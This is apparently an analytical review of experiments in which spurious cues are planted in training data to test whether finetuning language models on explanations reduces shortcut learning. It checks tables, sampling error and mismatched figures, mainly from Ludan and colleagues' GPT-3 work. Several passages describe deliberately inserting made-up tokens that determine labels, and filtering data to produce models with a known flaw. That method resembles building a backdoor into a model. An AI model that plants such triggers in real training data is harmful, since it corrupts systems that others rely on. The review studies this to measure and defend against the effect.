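By this estimate, GPT-3 followed sentence length on about half of the test examples after standard finetuning and on a third after finetuning with explanations. GPT-3 probably doesn't switch between two separate rules like this, but we can check the estimate against the prediction-feature correlation, which should equal *p* under the same assumptions and with an even split of cues and predictions. The reported correlations are 0.467 and 0.291, slightly below the estimates but with almost the same ratio between them. Some discrepancy is expected because length correlates weakly with the label (−0.114) in the ordinary e-SNLI sample.

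The formula doesn't work when *a* is close to 50%, because a model that is already guessing loses no accuracy by following the cue. Ada, the smallest GPT-3 model in the experiments, scored 52.4% on ComVE after unskewed training with explanations and 48.4% after training with the length cue. That makes *p* 0.040/0.024, or 1.67, but a share can't exceed 1. For T5-base, another small model, *a* is 49.8% and *A* is 51.2% in the same condition, so *p* is 7.

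The accuracy drop is misleading in the same cases, though less obviously. Ada's accuracy fell by 34.4 points after standard finetuning but only 4.0 points with explanations, mostly because explanations had lowered the baseline. Its predictions with explanations still had a correlation of 0.778 with the cue, compared with 0.870 after standard finetuning.

### Inserting a cue instead of filtering for it

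Another way to plant a cue is to add it to the text. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) did this in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* to test methods that highlight the words a classifier relies on. To be certain which words those were, they made up tokens that occurred nowhere in the dataset. They sampled ordinary examples, inserted the tokens at random positions and set the label according to the tokens, regardless of the rest of the text. In one version, the order of two tokens determined the label. The new examples made each dataset 20% larger.

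Checks confirmed that the models had learned the shortcut. BERT models trained on the mixed data scored at least 99.7% on test examples that all contained the tokens, while models trained on the original data scored 50%.

Unlike a username, an inserted token does not naturally occur with particular other features of a text. An experimenter can add it to any text and compare the model's predictions with and without it. *Belief-Sim* (2026) reports a *flip rate*, the share of predictions that change when a cue is removed or perturbed. The flip rate measures the cue's effect directly, whereas prediction-feature correlation compares separate texts that may also differ in other ways. But the flip rate requires pairs of original and edited texts, and it is hard to see how to change a text's length or cluster without changing anything else.

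Inserting cues makes the text unnatural. Bastings and colleagues worried that a model might treat examples with strange tokens differently, so for the two-token cues they also inserted single tokens into ordinary examples without changing the labels. Other researchers have used cues that fit the text better. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used the names of actors in film reviews, and *Truth over Tricks* (2025) describes using a language model to change the word choice or sentiment of texts.

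Filtering also suits explanation-based finetuning better than the procedure of Bastings and colleagues because it keeps the original labels, so the human explanations still fit. If a token determines the label instead, a glowing review can be labeled negative, and nobody can write a sensible explanation of that label.

### Tests in which the cue points the wrong way

On an unskewed test set, the cue still suggests the right answer about half the time. Some experimenters instead reverse the correlation in the test set. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, filtered restaurant reviews so that those mentioning ambiance always had a high sentiment score and the others a low one. They then tested Llama 3 8B Instruct on reviews with the opposite pattern. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, used the same kind of filter to produce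 models with a known flaw, then tested them on 4,279 reviews that contradict the cue.

If the cue always points to the wrong label in a two-label test, a model that always follows the cue scores 0%, instead of the 50% it would score if the cue pointed to the right label half the time. This makes reliance on the cue easier to see. However, every wrong answer now matches the cue, so a model that guesses at random would seem to follow the cue half the time.

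Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had dealt with part of this problem in *Learning Which Features Matter* by first checking what each model could learn. They trained versions of RoBERTa separately on a grammatical rule and on a surface cue, such as whether a sentence contained "the", and excluded any model that could not learn both. They then trained models on generated sentences whose labels fitted both the rule and the cue, and tested them on sentences where the two conflicted. The score was the Matthews correlation between predictions and labels, where 1 meant that the model had learned the grammatical rule and −1 that it had learned the surface cue.

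Ludan and colleagues test how well the model can learn the task by training it on unskewed data, but they don't test how well it can learn the cue. For example, after standard finetuning on ComVE, GPT-3's predictions had a correlation of only 0.060 with the plural-noun cue. This could be because the model learned the task instead, or because it could not easily detect the cue.

Reliance on a cue is best measured by testing the model with the cue on the right answer, on a wrong answer, and absent. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) finetuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to reason in internal vectors instead of words, using questions preceded by a passage about the correct answer. The model's accuracy was close to 100% when the passage concerned the correct answer and close to 0% when it concerned a wrong one. Without any passage it was 13%, compared with slightly over 60%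 for a model trained without passages. Testing only with passages about wrong answers would not have revealed that the model could barely answer the questions without a passage.

### Sampling error, single runs and remaining artifacts

With 500 test examples, the standard error is 1.8 points for an accuracy of 80% and 2.2 points for an accuracy of 50%. An accuracy drop is the difference between two accuracies, and comparing two methods' drops involves four, so gaps of a few points may be due to chance. Averaging over the cues only partly reduces this error, because all the cues on a dataset share the same baseline, and an error in the baseline shifts every drop by the same amount.

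The finetuning itself seems to vary even more. Ludan and colleagues do not report repeated runs with different random seeds, but they report results for the present-tense cue on e-SNLI twice. In one case, standard finetuning scored 76.0% and explanation-based finetuning scored 86.6%, a benefit of 10.6 points. In the other, the scores were 85.8% and 88.0%, a benefit of 2.2 points. They do not explain the difference. Repeated runs would have been affordable, since training and testing the largest GPT-3 model once with every cue, dataset and method cost about $340 at the prices given in the paper.

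Wichers and colleagues averaged their results on the restaurant reviews over at least ten runs. Africa and Mani used five seeds for models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, but only one for the 70-billion models because of the computing required. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, trained 30 small image classifiers in each of their main settings, and their results show why repeats matter. Ten classifiers trained on the same 50 drawings of foxes and cats, using only the labels, agreed with each other on just 56% of test images on average when compared in pairs. Large pretrained models probably vary much less, but the two e-SNLI results suggest that they still vary considerably.

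The planted cues also differ from those in most real data. Ludan and colleagues acknowledge that a single perfect cue may not be realistic and suggest testing several weak cues together. All their tasks have two labels, so the results may not carry over to tasks with many labels.

Finally, even the unskewed e-SNLI data contain cues other than the planted one, such as negation and other writing habits of the SNLI crowd workers. These cues appear in both the training and test sets and may account for part of GPT-3's 91.6% baseline accuracy. Neither the accuracy drop nor the prediction-feature correlation would show this, because they also help predict the labels in the test set.

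## Results with planted cues on GPT-3

Ludan and colleagues ran their main experiments on davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion parameters. The table averages their results over the four general cues: sentence length, present tense, plural noun and embedding cluster. Each cue matched the label perfectly in training, and people wrote all the explanations. Each cell lists the result for standard finetuning first, then the result for explanation-based finetuning.

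| Dataset | Accuracy without a planted cue | Average accuracy with a planted cue | Average accuracy drop | Average prediction-feature correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComVE | 97.0% / 95.6% | 91.9% / 91.7% | −5.1 / −3.9 | 0.140 / 0.095 |
| CREAK | 84.2% / 85.0% | 69.1% / 79.1% | −15.1 / −6.0 | 0.540 / 0.232 |
| e-SNLI | 91.6% / 89.2% | 71.4% / 84.4% | −20.3 / −4.9 | 0.494 / 0.179 |
| SBIC | 79.0% / 75.0% | 67.9% / 70.4% | −11.2 / −4.7 | 0.363 / 0.161 |

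Finetuning with explanations clearly helped on CREAK and e-SNLI. The most striking case is the cluster cue on e-SNLI, which lowered the accuracy of standard finetuning from 91.6% to 70.6%. The model finetuned with explanations scored 89.2% with or without the cue.

Explanations helped much less on the other two datasets. On ComVE, the cues did little harm under either method, and average accuracy was 0.2 points lower with explanations. On SBIC, explanations made the average drop in accuracy 6.5 points smaller, but 4 of those points come from a lower starting accuracy and only 2.5 from more correct answers.

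Explanations made GPT-3 more robust in 14 of the 16 combinations of cue and dataset by Ludan and colleagues' criterion, which requires both a smaller drop in accuracy and a lower correlation. Both exceptions are on ComVE, and in each the drops differ by less than a point. Explanations raised accuracy itself in 12 of the 16 combinations.

Without a planted cue, finetuning with explanations lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on ComVE, 2.4 on e-SNLI and 4.0 on SBIC, and raised it by 0.8 on CREAK. The SBIC loss looks too large, because the model with explanations scored 80.6% after training on SBIC data skewed by the plural-noun cue but only 75.0% after training on ordinary data. A misleading cue should not improve a classifier, so the 75.0% baseline is probably an unlucky run. If the true baseline were 79.0%, as for standard finetuning, explanations would not lower accuracy on ordinary SBIC data,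 but they would reduce the accuracy drop by about 2.5 points instead of 6.5.

### Reliance on the cue

Explanations raised accuracy mainly where standard finetuning had made the model rely on the cue. In the 12 cases where accuracy rose, the standard model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.470 with the cue, compared with 0.128 in the other four. Ludan and colleagues suggest that when a model hasn't picked up the cue, also having to learn to write explanations only makes it learn the labels less well.

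Part of this pattern arises because a model that does not rely on the cue loses no accuracy to it, so explanations have nothing to restore. On ComVE with the plural-noun cue, standard finetuning scored 96.8%, compared with 97.0% on ordinary data, so no defence could have improved accuracy much.

Finetuning with explanations does not always help much, even when the standard model relies heavily on a cue. The standard model's predictions correlated strongly with sentence length on both CREAK (0.847) and SBIC (0.770). On CREAK, explanations reduced the correlation to 0.325 and raised accuracy from 60.4% to 80.2%. On SBIC, the correlation fell only to 0.670, and accuracy rose from 50.4% to 53.4%, which is still close to guessing.

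### How strong the cue has to be

A trainer who doesn't know whether the data contain a spurious cue has to weigh the possible benefit of explanations against their drawbacks. Ludan and colleagues varied the strength of the cluster cue on e-SNLI to find the point where the benefit starts to outweigh the drawbacks. The leads below are the accuracy with explanations minus the accuracy with standard finetuning.

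| Correlation of cue and label in training | With explanations, 1,000 examples | Lead | With explanations, 4,000 examples | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 86.8% | −4.6 | 89.8% | −4.6 |
| 0.6 | 82.8% | −3.0 | 90.6% | −0.2 |
| 0.8 | 87.0% | +2.8 | 89.8% | +1.4 |
| 0.9 | 86.8% | +5.8 | 91.0% | +7.8 |
| 1.0 | 79.8% | +18.4 | 87.6% | +28.8 |

Finetuning with explanations gave higher accuracy than finetuning without them when the correlation between cue and label was 0.8 or higher. At 0.8, 90% of the training examples in the chosen cluster have the label True. This cue is much stronger than the general cues in the ordinary training samples of the four datasets, whose correlations with the labels range from −0.226 to 0.378. At these weaker correlations, explanations would probably have lowered accuracy on e-SNLI.

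With 1,000 examples and a cue strength (training correlation) of 0.6, explanations reduced reliance on the cue. The correlation between predictions and cluster was 0.211 after standard finetuning and 0.147 with explanations. But the explanations caused more errors than this reduction prevented. At a cue strength of 0.2, the correlation was slightly higher with explanations, at 0.097 compared with 0.044. The standard model's correlation rose to 0.367 at a cue strength of 0.9 and 0.769 at 1.0. With explanations, it stayed at or below 0.147 up to a cue strength of 0.9 and reached only 0.239 at 1.0.

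### Four times as much data

With 4,000 examples instead of 1,000, the average lead of explanation-based finetuning across the five cue strengths grew from 3.9 to 6.6 points. About three quarters of that growth came from the perfectly correlated cue, but at a correlation of 0.8 the lead shrank.

Ludan and colleagues also tried 4,000 examples on ComVE and SBIC with the sentence-length and present-tense cues. They chose these conditions because explanations had shown little benefit under them. The cues again matched the labels perfectly.

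| Dataset and cue | Standard, 1,000 → 4,000 examples | With explanations, 1,000 → 4,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| ComVE, present tense | 93.6% → 81.6% | 89.4% → 94.8% |
| ComVE, sentence length | 91.4% → 83.2% | 89.4% → 89.0% |
| SBIC, present tense | 78.6% → 65.4% | 77.4% → 77.0% |
| SBIC, sentence length | 50.4% → 50.4% | 53.4% → 53.4% |

With more training examples, explanation-based finetuning went on average from about a point behind standard finetuning to 8.4 points ahead, almost entirely because standard finetuning got worse. On ComVE, the correlation between the standard model's predictions and the present-tense cue rose from 0.074 to 0.316. Ludan and colleagues had expected something like this, reasoning that more examples make a cue easier to learn and overfit. If they are right, the weak results on ComVE in the main table are partly due to a training set too small for the model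 to learn the shortcut.

The comparison does not isolate the amount of data, however. To save money, Ludan and colleagues trained on the 4,000 examples for one epoch (one pass through the data) with a higher learning rate, but on the 1,000 examples for four epochs. The model processed 4,000 examples in both cases, counting repeats. Training on each explanation only once might reduce memorisation of its wording, which would favour finetuning with explanations for reasons unrelated to the cue.

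The new settings don't seem to harm standard finetuning in general. They raised its accuracy from 91.4% to 94.4% on e-SNLI with a weak cue (a correlation of 0.2). So the falls on ComVE and SBIC probably reflect a stronger shortcut, though the higher learning rate may have strengthened it as much as the additional data did. Training on 4,000 unskewed ComVE and SBIC examples with the same settings would have helped separate these explanations, but Ludan and colleagues report no such runs.

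The two accuracies in the last row are also the same at both sizes, although the reported correlations differ, so somebody probably copied the accuracies from one line to the other. Without that row, the average lead at 4,000 examples is 10.2 points.

### The cues specific to each dataset

The general cues are somewhat artificial. Ludan and colleagues also designed cues for individual datasets. These resemble features that could mislead a model in practice, and the results with them are far more uneven.

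| Dataset and cue | Accuracy, standard / with explanations | Accuracy drop | Prediction-feature correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComVE, swapped word is a noun | 93.6% / 90.4% | −3.4 / −5.3 | 0.055 / 0.097 |
| CREAK, high perplexity | 80.5% / 79.0% | −3.7 / −6.0 | 0.112 / −0.026 |
| e-SNLI, female words | 55.8% / 86.6% | −35.8 / −2.6 | 0.684 / 0.080 |
| SBIC, username mention | 42.6% / 38.3% | −36.4 / −36.7 | 0.991 / 0.915 |

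Among the davinci experiments, explanation-based finetuning helped most against the female-words cue. After standard finetuning on the skewed e-SNLI data, GPT-3 did only slightly better than chance on ordinary test pairs. Finetuning with explanations restored almost all of the lost accuracy.

On the other three datasets, accuracy was lower with explanations. For ComVE and CREAK, this fits the earlier pattern, since models had barely picked up those cues under standard finetuning. The username cue is an exception. Under standard finetuning, the model lost a lot of accuracy by relying almost completely on usernames, and adding explanations restored none of it.

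### Why explanations failed against usernames

Ludan and colleagues introduce their method with this cue. Their first figure shows the harmless post to @AnonymousCookie, which GPT-3 marks as offensive after standard finetuning and as inoffensive after finetuning with explanations. In the caption they write that explanations make GPT-3 more robust to the cue, but the measurements in their appendix contradict this. With explanations, accuracy was lower and the drop was slightly larger. Only the correlation improved, falling from 0.991 to 0.915. GPT-3 did better on SBIC without finetuning, scoring 56.6% with no examples in its prompt and 72.0% with ten.

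The correct answer about @AnonymousCookie was therefore an exception. If about half of the test posts contain a username, a correlation of 0.915 means that the model departed from the username rule on roughly 4% of all test posts. Its accuracy was 4.3 points lower than the standard model's, which followed the rule almost perfectly. If both models were tested on the same posts, most of those departures must have been mistakes. The posts may have differed, though, because accuracy on 500 posts can only be a multiple of 0.2%, and 38.3% isn't one.

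Ludan and colleagues attribute the failure to the shallow cue, since a model only has to detect the token "@". That explains why GPT-3 learned it so easily, but not why explanations helped so little. The reason may lie in the SBIC explanations. Ludan and colleagues took the dataset from the collection in *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts* (Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues, 2021). SBIC originally recorded which group a post targets and which stereotype it implies, and Marasović and colleagues used rules to turn those records into full sentences. They gave every inoffensive post the same explanation: "This post does not imply anything offensive."

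For half of the training set, the explanation contains no more information than the label. A model that finds no "@" sign can write the fixed sentence without reading the rest of the post. For an offensive post, it usually has to name a group or a stereotype, which requires reading the post. But it can still use the username to choose the type of explanation before looking for a group or stereotype to name. On CREAK and e-SNLI, by contrast, people wrote a separate explanation for each example, so a false claim about the kidney needs a different explanation from a false claim about street art.

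This account also fits the sentence-length cue, which remained strong with explanations on SBIC but became much weaker on CREAK. The present-tense cue on SBIC is evidence against it, because in the runs with 4,000 examples, explanations reduced the correlation with that cue from 0.387 to −0.001 even though they used the same kind of rule-made sentences. The fixed explanation may therefore matter only when a cue is very easy to detect. Rewriting the 500 inoffensive explanations so that each one discusses its own post would test the idea directly.

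### Mismatches in the published figures

Several published figures disagree with one another, most visibly those for CREAK. Ludan and colleagues state in the abstract that explanations reduced the average accuracy drop by 9.1 points, which matches their table. In the discussion of the results, they give 11.3 points instead, and they put the gain in accuracy at 12.1 points where the table implies 10.0. Both higher figures would be correct if the average accuracy with explanations were 81.2% instead of 79.1%, so they probably come from an earlier set of results.

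The mistake also affects the overall result. Ludan and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of 6.9 points across the four datasets, but that average depends on the incorrect figure of 12.1, and the table gives 6.3 instead.

On SBIC, the printed average correlation with explanations is 0.161, but the four values it should summarise have a mean of 0.287. The difference comes from the sentence-length cue, for which Ludan and colleagues report 0.670 in the main results and 0.166 in the comparison of training-set sizes. Only 0.166 produces the printed average. But 0.670 is much more plausible, because the model scored 53.4% with this cue, over 20 points below its baseline, and it could hardly have lost so much while almost ignoring the cue. The value for the present-tense cue is also 0.166, which suggests a copying error. If 0.670 is right, explanations reduced the average correlation on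 SBIC by about 0.085, less than half the reported 0.202.

The table also slightly overstates the average accuracy drops for SBIC. It lists 11.2 and 4.7 points, but the individual results average 10.6 and 4.2. The gap between the two methods hardly changes.

Other disagreements are between results for what should be the same condition, with 1,000 training examples and a perfect cue or none:

| Condition | Standard finetuning | With explanations |
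|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, no planted cue | 91.6% or 88.0% | 89.2% |
| e-SNLI, present tense | 76.0% or 85.8% | 86.6% or 88.0% |
| e-SNLI, embedding cluster | 70.6% or 61.4% | 89.2%, 88.6% or 79.8% |
| ComVE, present tense | 93.6% | 93.0% or 89.4% |

Accuracy differs by more than nine points between the two sets of cluster results for both methods, but explanation-based finetuning leads by almost the same margin in each (18.6 and 18.4 points). Random variation between training runs would be unlikely to shift both methods equally, so a different sample of examples or a new division into clusters seems a more likely cause. In that case, the comparison between the methods is more reliable than the raw accuracies suggest.

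The present-tense results don't give the same reassurance, because the lead itself changes. The choice of figures also affects the average benefit on e-SNLI, the dataset where the method did best. The reduction in the accuracy drop is 15.4 points in the main table, 11.8 with the lower baseline of 88.0%, and 9.7 with the other present-tense results as well. The benefit remains large, but these estimates vary too much for the decimal in 15.4 to mean much.

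### Which differences are large enough to trust

Because there are no repeated runs of GPT-3, the size of the random variation has to be estimated from other research. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, finetuned BERT 100 times on the same MultiNLI data. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test examples. But on sentence pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not entail the second, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. Training runs that score about the same on familiar data can therefore differ widely when a shortcut stops working, as it does in the tests with planted cues.

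Larger and newer models also vary between training runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) finetuned a current open model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the training data and some initial values. The three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The standard deviation of 4.4 points was larger than most of the effects they were trying to interpret. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports that the variation depends heavily on the task. Over five seeds, the variance in accuracy was 18.22 on one task (a standard deviation of 4.3 points) and 0.07 on another. The paper suggests that larger datasets and simpler decisions make results more stable, and 1,000 examples is a small dataset.

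Kirouane and Petrocheilos also calculate how many runs a fair comparison needs. To have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference of Δ points at the usual 5% significance level, when single runs have a standard deviation of σ, each method needs about

*n* = 2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ]²

runs. The value of σ for GPT-3 is unknown, but 4.4 is a reasonable guess for illustration. Detecting the 2.4-point cost of explanations on ordinary e-SNLI data would then take about 71 runs of each method. The 30.8-point gain with the female-words cue would need only one.

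The benefits on CREAK and e-SNLI are unlikely to be noise. Explanations raised accuracy for all eight combinations of general cue and dataset, by 5.0 to 19.8 points. If explanations made no difference, the chance of eight gains out of eight would be 1 in 256. The 1.2-point benefit on ComVE could easily be noise, and so could most of the differences on SBIC.

The effect on accuracy on ordinary data is harder to judge. On e-SNLI, explanation-based finetuning is 2.4 points worse than standard finetuning if the baseline is 91.6%, but 1.2 points better if it is 88.0%. However, it was 4.6 points worse with the weakest cluster cue at both training-set sizes, which suggests that the loss on e-SNLI is real.

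Nobody can repeat the original runs to settle these questions. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, davinci and every model finetuned from it through the original service shut down on 4 January 2024. The page gives 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for davinci-002, one of the recommended replacements.

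## Which models benefit

Ludan and colleagues repeated their planted-cue experiments on six smaller models: GPT-3 Ada, Babbage and Curie, OPT-1.3B, T5-base, and BART-base. They conclude that explanations help larger models more. The table averages their results over the four datasets and the four general cues, and includes davinci for comparison. Each pair gives the result for standard finetuning first and explanation-based finetuning second. The gains are calculated before rounding.

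| Model | Accuracy without a planted cue | Accuracy with a planted cue | Gain with a cue | Prediction-feature correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 davinci | 88.0% / 86.2% | 75.2% / 81.5% | +6.3 | 0.39 / 0.20 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 86.4% / 81.3% | 64.6% / 73.1% | +8.4 | 0.56 / 0.33 |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 83.2% / 76.8% | 58.7% / 63.8% | +5.1 | 0.68 / 0.51 |
| GPT-3 Ada | 79.7% / 66.5% | 56.0% / 57.8% | +1.8 | 0.73 / 0.61 |
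| OPT-1.3B | 79.1% / 73.7% | 61.7% / 62.2% | +0.5 | 0.49 / 0.30 |
| T5-base | 71.9% / 53.0% | 62.0% / 49.7% | −12.3 | 0.49 / 0.31 |
| BART-base | 68.7% / 47.8% | 55.4% / 49.2% | −6.2 | 0.66 / 0.50 |

Explanations lowered the average correlation with the cue in all seven models, but they raised accuracy substantially only in Babbage, Curie and Davinci. Ada gained a little but still scored only 57.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. T5 and BART became much less accurate.

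### Size within the GPT-3 family

The accuracy gain increases with model size from Ada to Curie, but is smaller for Davinci, the largest model. Ludan and colleagues write that Curie gets 95% of Davinci's gain, but the figure calculated from their tables is 134%.

The exception comes from one dataset, ComVE, where explanations raised Curie's accuracy by 13.7 points but left davinci's almost unchanged, because davinci had hardly learned the cues there. On the other three datasets, the gains are 1.8 points for Ada, 3.4 for Babbage, 6.7 for Curie and 8.5 for davinci.

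Another way to allow for this is to measure the share of lost accuracy that explanations restored. With standard finetuning, the planted cues lowered Ada's accuracy by 23.7 points on average, and explanations restored 1.8 of those points, or 8%. The share was 21% for Babbage, 39% for Curie and 49% for davinci. By this measure, larger GPT-3 models do benefit more.

Model size made little difference on SBIC, where the gains were 0.2, 1.8, −0.1 and 2.4 points from the smallest model to the largest. This fits the idea that the fixed explanation for inoffensive posts limited the gains, since a bigger model could learn no more from it than a smaller one.

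### How large the GPT-3 models were

Ludan and colleagues give the sizes as 2.7 billion parameters for Ada, 6.7 billion for Babbage, 13 billion for Curie and 175 billion for davinci. The first three figures are probably too high. EleutherAI compared the four models' scores on standard benchmarks with the scores OpenAI had published for GPT-3 models of known size. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, Ada got 51.6% right, while OpenAI's 350-million-parameter model got 54.3% and its 2.7-billion-parameter model got 67.1%. Over all the benchmarks, the best matches were 350 million for Ada, 1.3 billion for Babbage, 6.7 billion for Curie and 175 billion for davinci. EleutherAI calls this evidence suggestive, not conclusive.

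A post on OpenAI's forum, *Model index for Researchers, are these descriptions correct?*, quotes an OpenAI page that supports the lower figures. The page listed Curie at 6.7 billion parameters and Babbage at 1 billion, and did not list Ada.

The order of the four models stays the same, so the trend within GPT-3 holds, but comparisons with the other families change. Ludan and colleagues suggest that T5-base (220 million parameters) and BART-base (110 million) lost accuracy because they are much smaller than the rest. If Ada has 350 million, it is not much bigger than T5-base, but it gained 1.8 points while T5-base lost 12.3. OPT-1.3B would be about as large as Babbage but gained a tenth as much. Size alone therefore explains the differences between families poorly. If Curie has 6.7 billion parameters, the method can work well at a size many people can finetune themselves.

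### When a smaller accuracy drop is bad news

The accuracy drop makes the small models look far better than they are, and not only for BART with the cluster cue. Averaged over the four cues on e-SNLI, finetuning with explanations reduced BART's drop from 30.6 points to 2.1, but only because it already scored below chance without a cue. With the cues it scored 44.1%, compared with 55.0% for standard finetuning.

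The reduction in the accuracy drop equals the accuracy that models gain from explanations when there is a cue plus the accuracy they lose when there is none. A method can therefore reduce the drop by doing worse on data without the cue. Explanations reduced Ada's drop by 15.0 points, of which 13.2 came from this loss. They reduced davinci's by 8.0 points, of which only 1.75 came from the loss. Ranking the GPT-3 models by this measure would make Ada, the smallest, appear to benefit most.

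Ludan and colleagues add the prediction-feature correlation to their definition of robustness, but this does not solve the problem. By this definition, T5 finetuned with explanations is more robust than T5 with standard finetuning in 11 of the 16 combinations of dataset and cue, although it is less accurate in all 16.

The correlations show that explanations sometimes reduce a model's accuracy drop without reducing its reliance on the cue. When the cue was sentence length, explanations reduced BART's drop on e-SNLI from 31.2 points to 2.8, but the correlation between its predictions and sentence length rose slightly, from 0.724 to 0.745.

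Some of these scores are lower than guessing would produce. T5 with explanations scored 41.4% on ordinary CREAK data, almost four standard errors below 50%. Perhaps some of its outputs contained no valid label, which would be a formatting failure rather than an error of judgement.

### Do small models fail because they explain badly?

Ludan and colleagues propose that small models lose accuracy because they write poor explanations. The results on data without a planted cue are mostly consistent with this. Finetuning with explanations lowered accuracy by 13.2 points for Ada, 6.4 for Babbage, 5.1 for Curie, 1.75 for davinci, 5.4 for OPT, 19.0 for T5 and 20.9 for BART. Ada's loss was also smallest on SBIC, where the explanations are easiest to learn because half of them are the same sentence.

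But Ludan and colleagues did not measure the quality of the explanations, and another experiment shows that a small model does not always collapse when it is finetuned with explanations. Ross and colleagues also finetuned BART-base on 1,000 e-SNLI examples, but on the harder version of the task, with three labels. The model scored 75.4% without explanations and 75.6% with them. Unlike Ludan and colleagues, Ross and colleagues put the label before the explanation, mixed in copies of the examples with only the label, and allowed up to 50 passes through the data instead of four.

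The order of the explanation and the label may matter most here, since a bad explanation directly harms the label only when it comes first. Too little training could also explain much of the collapse, and no experiment on BART-base separates these two causes.

The OPT results are also hard to interpret, because Ludan and colleagues adjusted the model's training separately for different datasets and methods. On SBIC, for instance, the learning rate was six times higher with explanations than without. Given these differences in training, an average gain of half a point is weak evidence that explanations help OPT.

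Because explanations can lower accuracy when the data contain no spurious cue, whether to use the method as Ludan and colleagues applied it depends on the model and on how likely a cue is. Suppose a trainer's data contain either a perfect cue or none. Explanations then raise accuracy on average only if the chance of a cue exceeds loss / (loss + gain), where loss is the accuracy lost without a cue and gain is the accuracy gained with one. That threshold is 88% for Ada, 56% for Babbage, 38% for Curie and 22% for davinci. T5 and BART have no threshold, because explanations lowered their average accuracy in both situations.

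### Size trends in other experiments

Two other groups compared models of different sizes on shortcuts that occur naturally in NLI data. Ross and colleagues tested two sizes each of BART, GPT-2 and T5, from 140 to 774 million parameters. Within each family, the larger model generally benefited more or suffered less. With 1,000 training examples, explanations raised accuracy by 1.0 points for BART-base and 1.8 for BART-large on pairs that people had edited to change the label. Both gains are small, with standard errors of 0.6 and 0.3.

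The trend did not hold across model families. T5-large is nearly twice the size of BART-large but gained only 0.6 points on the same test. Ross and colleagues speculate that how a model was pretrained matters, since each of the three families had a different pretraining objective.

Kavumba and colleagues covered a much wider range of model sizes, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. They also used far more data, a third of e-SNLI and a third of ANLI, which is a set of NLI examples written to fool models. The table shows how many points explanations added on three tests. SNLI-Hard contains the examples that a hypothesis-only classifier got wrong, the edited pairs are similar to those above, and HANS contains pairs in which overlapping words can mislead. The HANS column averages its three parts.

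| Model | Parameters | SNLI-Hard | Edited pairs | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small | 60 million | +13.7 | +14.8 | −2.4 |
| BART-base | 125 million | +6.2 | +10.0 | +8.8 |
| BART-large | 400 million | +3.4 | +6.6 | +27.7 |
| T5-Large | 770 million | +6.6 | +10.2 | −6.4 |
| T5-3B | 3 billion | +5.7 | +9.0 | −12.5 |
| T0 | 11 billion | +1.5 | +1.1 | +15.0 |

Larger models were generally more accurate, but they did not gain more from explanation-based finetuning. On the first two tests, the smallest model gained the most and the largest gained the least. T0's result is not a fair test of the effect of size, because memory limits meant Kavumba and colleagues had to train it with a quarter of the batch size. Even without T0, the gains did not tend to increase with model size.

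On HANS, model family mattered more than size. Explanations helped both BART models and harmed the T5 models, with larger effects on the larger models in each family. T5-Small's loss of 2.4 points is another floor effect, since it started at only 2.4%.

The amount of training data may explain why T5-Small did so well. In a separate experiment with 20,000 e-SNLI examples, explanations lowered its accuracy on ordinary e-SNLI data by about 2 points, averaged over five wordings of the prompt, whereas with the larger training set they raised it by 6.4. A small model may need more examples before learning to explain stops lowering its accuracy on ordinary data. Even with 20,000 examples, T5-Small gained about 14 points from explanations on the edited pairs, where the usual shortcuts fail.

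### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the planted-cue comparison on a current open or frontier model, but models still need a defence. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) finetuned six open models from the Gemma 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. In one task, the models read a biography and decided whether the person was an attorney or a paralegal. Gender matched the job in 95% of the training examples, and the test set reversed the pattern.

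In the biography task, Matton and colleagues measured how often a model ranks a random example of one job above a random example of the other, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.762 before finetuning and 0.378 after finetuning on the label alone, so training had taught the models to follow gender. With balanced training data, the average was 0.945. In a second task, the models graded solutions to mathematics problems that came with somebody's opinion of the solution. They already followed the misleading opinion before finetuning (0.113), and training lowered the score slightly further (0.077). Matton and colleagues did not train any model on explanations. Doing so on the biography task would directly test whether Ludan and colleagues' result still holds.

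Using a larger model does not seem to remove the problem either. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) covers Llama models from 3 to 70 billion parameters. In one instruction-following test with a spurious feature in 90% of the data, accuracy after supervised finetuning was 33.8% for the smallest model and 31.4% for the largest.

In *CausalFlip*, Wang, Zhu and Li (2026) made the closest recent comparison of training with and without explanations, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They wrote pairs of similar questions with opposite answers. One question might ask whether umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon (no), and its partner whether the monsoon causes both (yes). They put one question from each pair in the training set and the other in the test set, so a model that copies the answer to the most similar training question gets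 the test question wrong.

| Causal structure | No finetuning | Answer only | Reasoning, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | 52.9% | 52.4% | 89.2% |
| Chain | 61.2% | 63.9% | 69.0% |
| Common effect | 62.9% | 65.5% | 85.6% |

Training on reasoning clearly helped, but whether it protected the model from a shortcut is less clear. A model that consistently copied the answer to the partner question would score close to 0%. The answer-only model scored within three points of the untrained one, so it may have learned very little. The reasoning was also unusually informative, since it consisted of stock sentences that state the causal structure and lead straight to the answer. When Wang and colleagues inserted irrelevant text before the reasoning, accuracy fell by 16 points on average.

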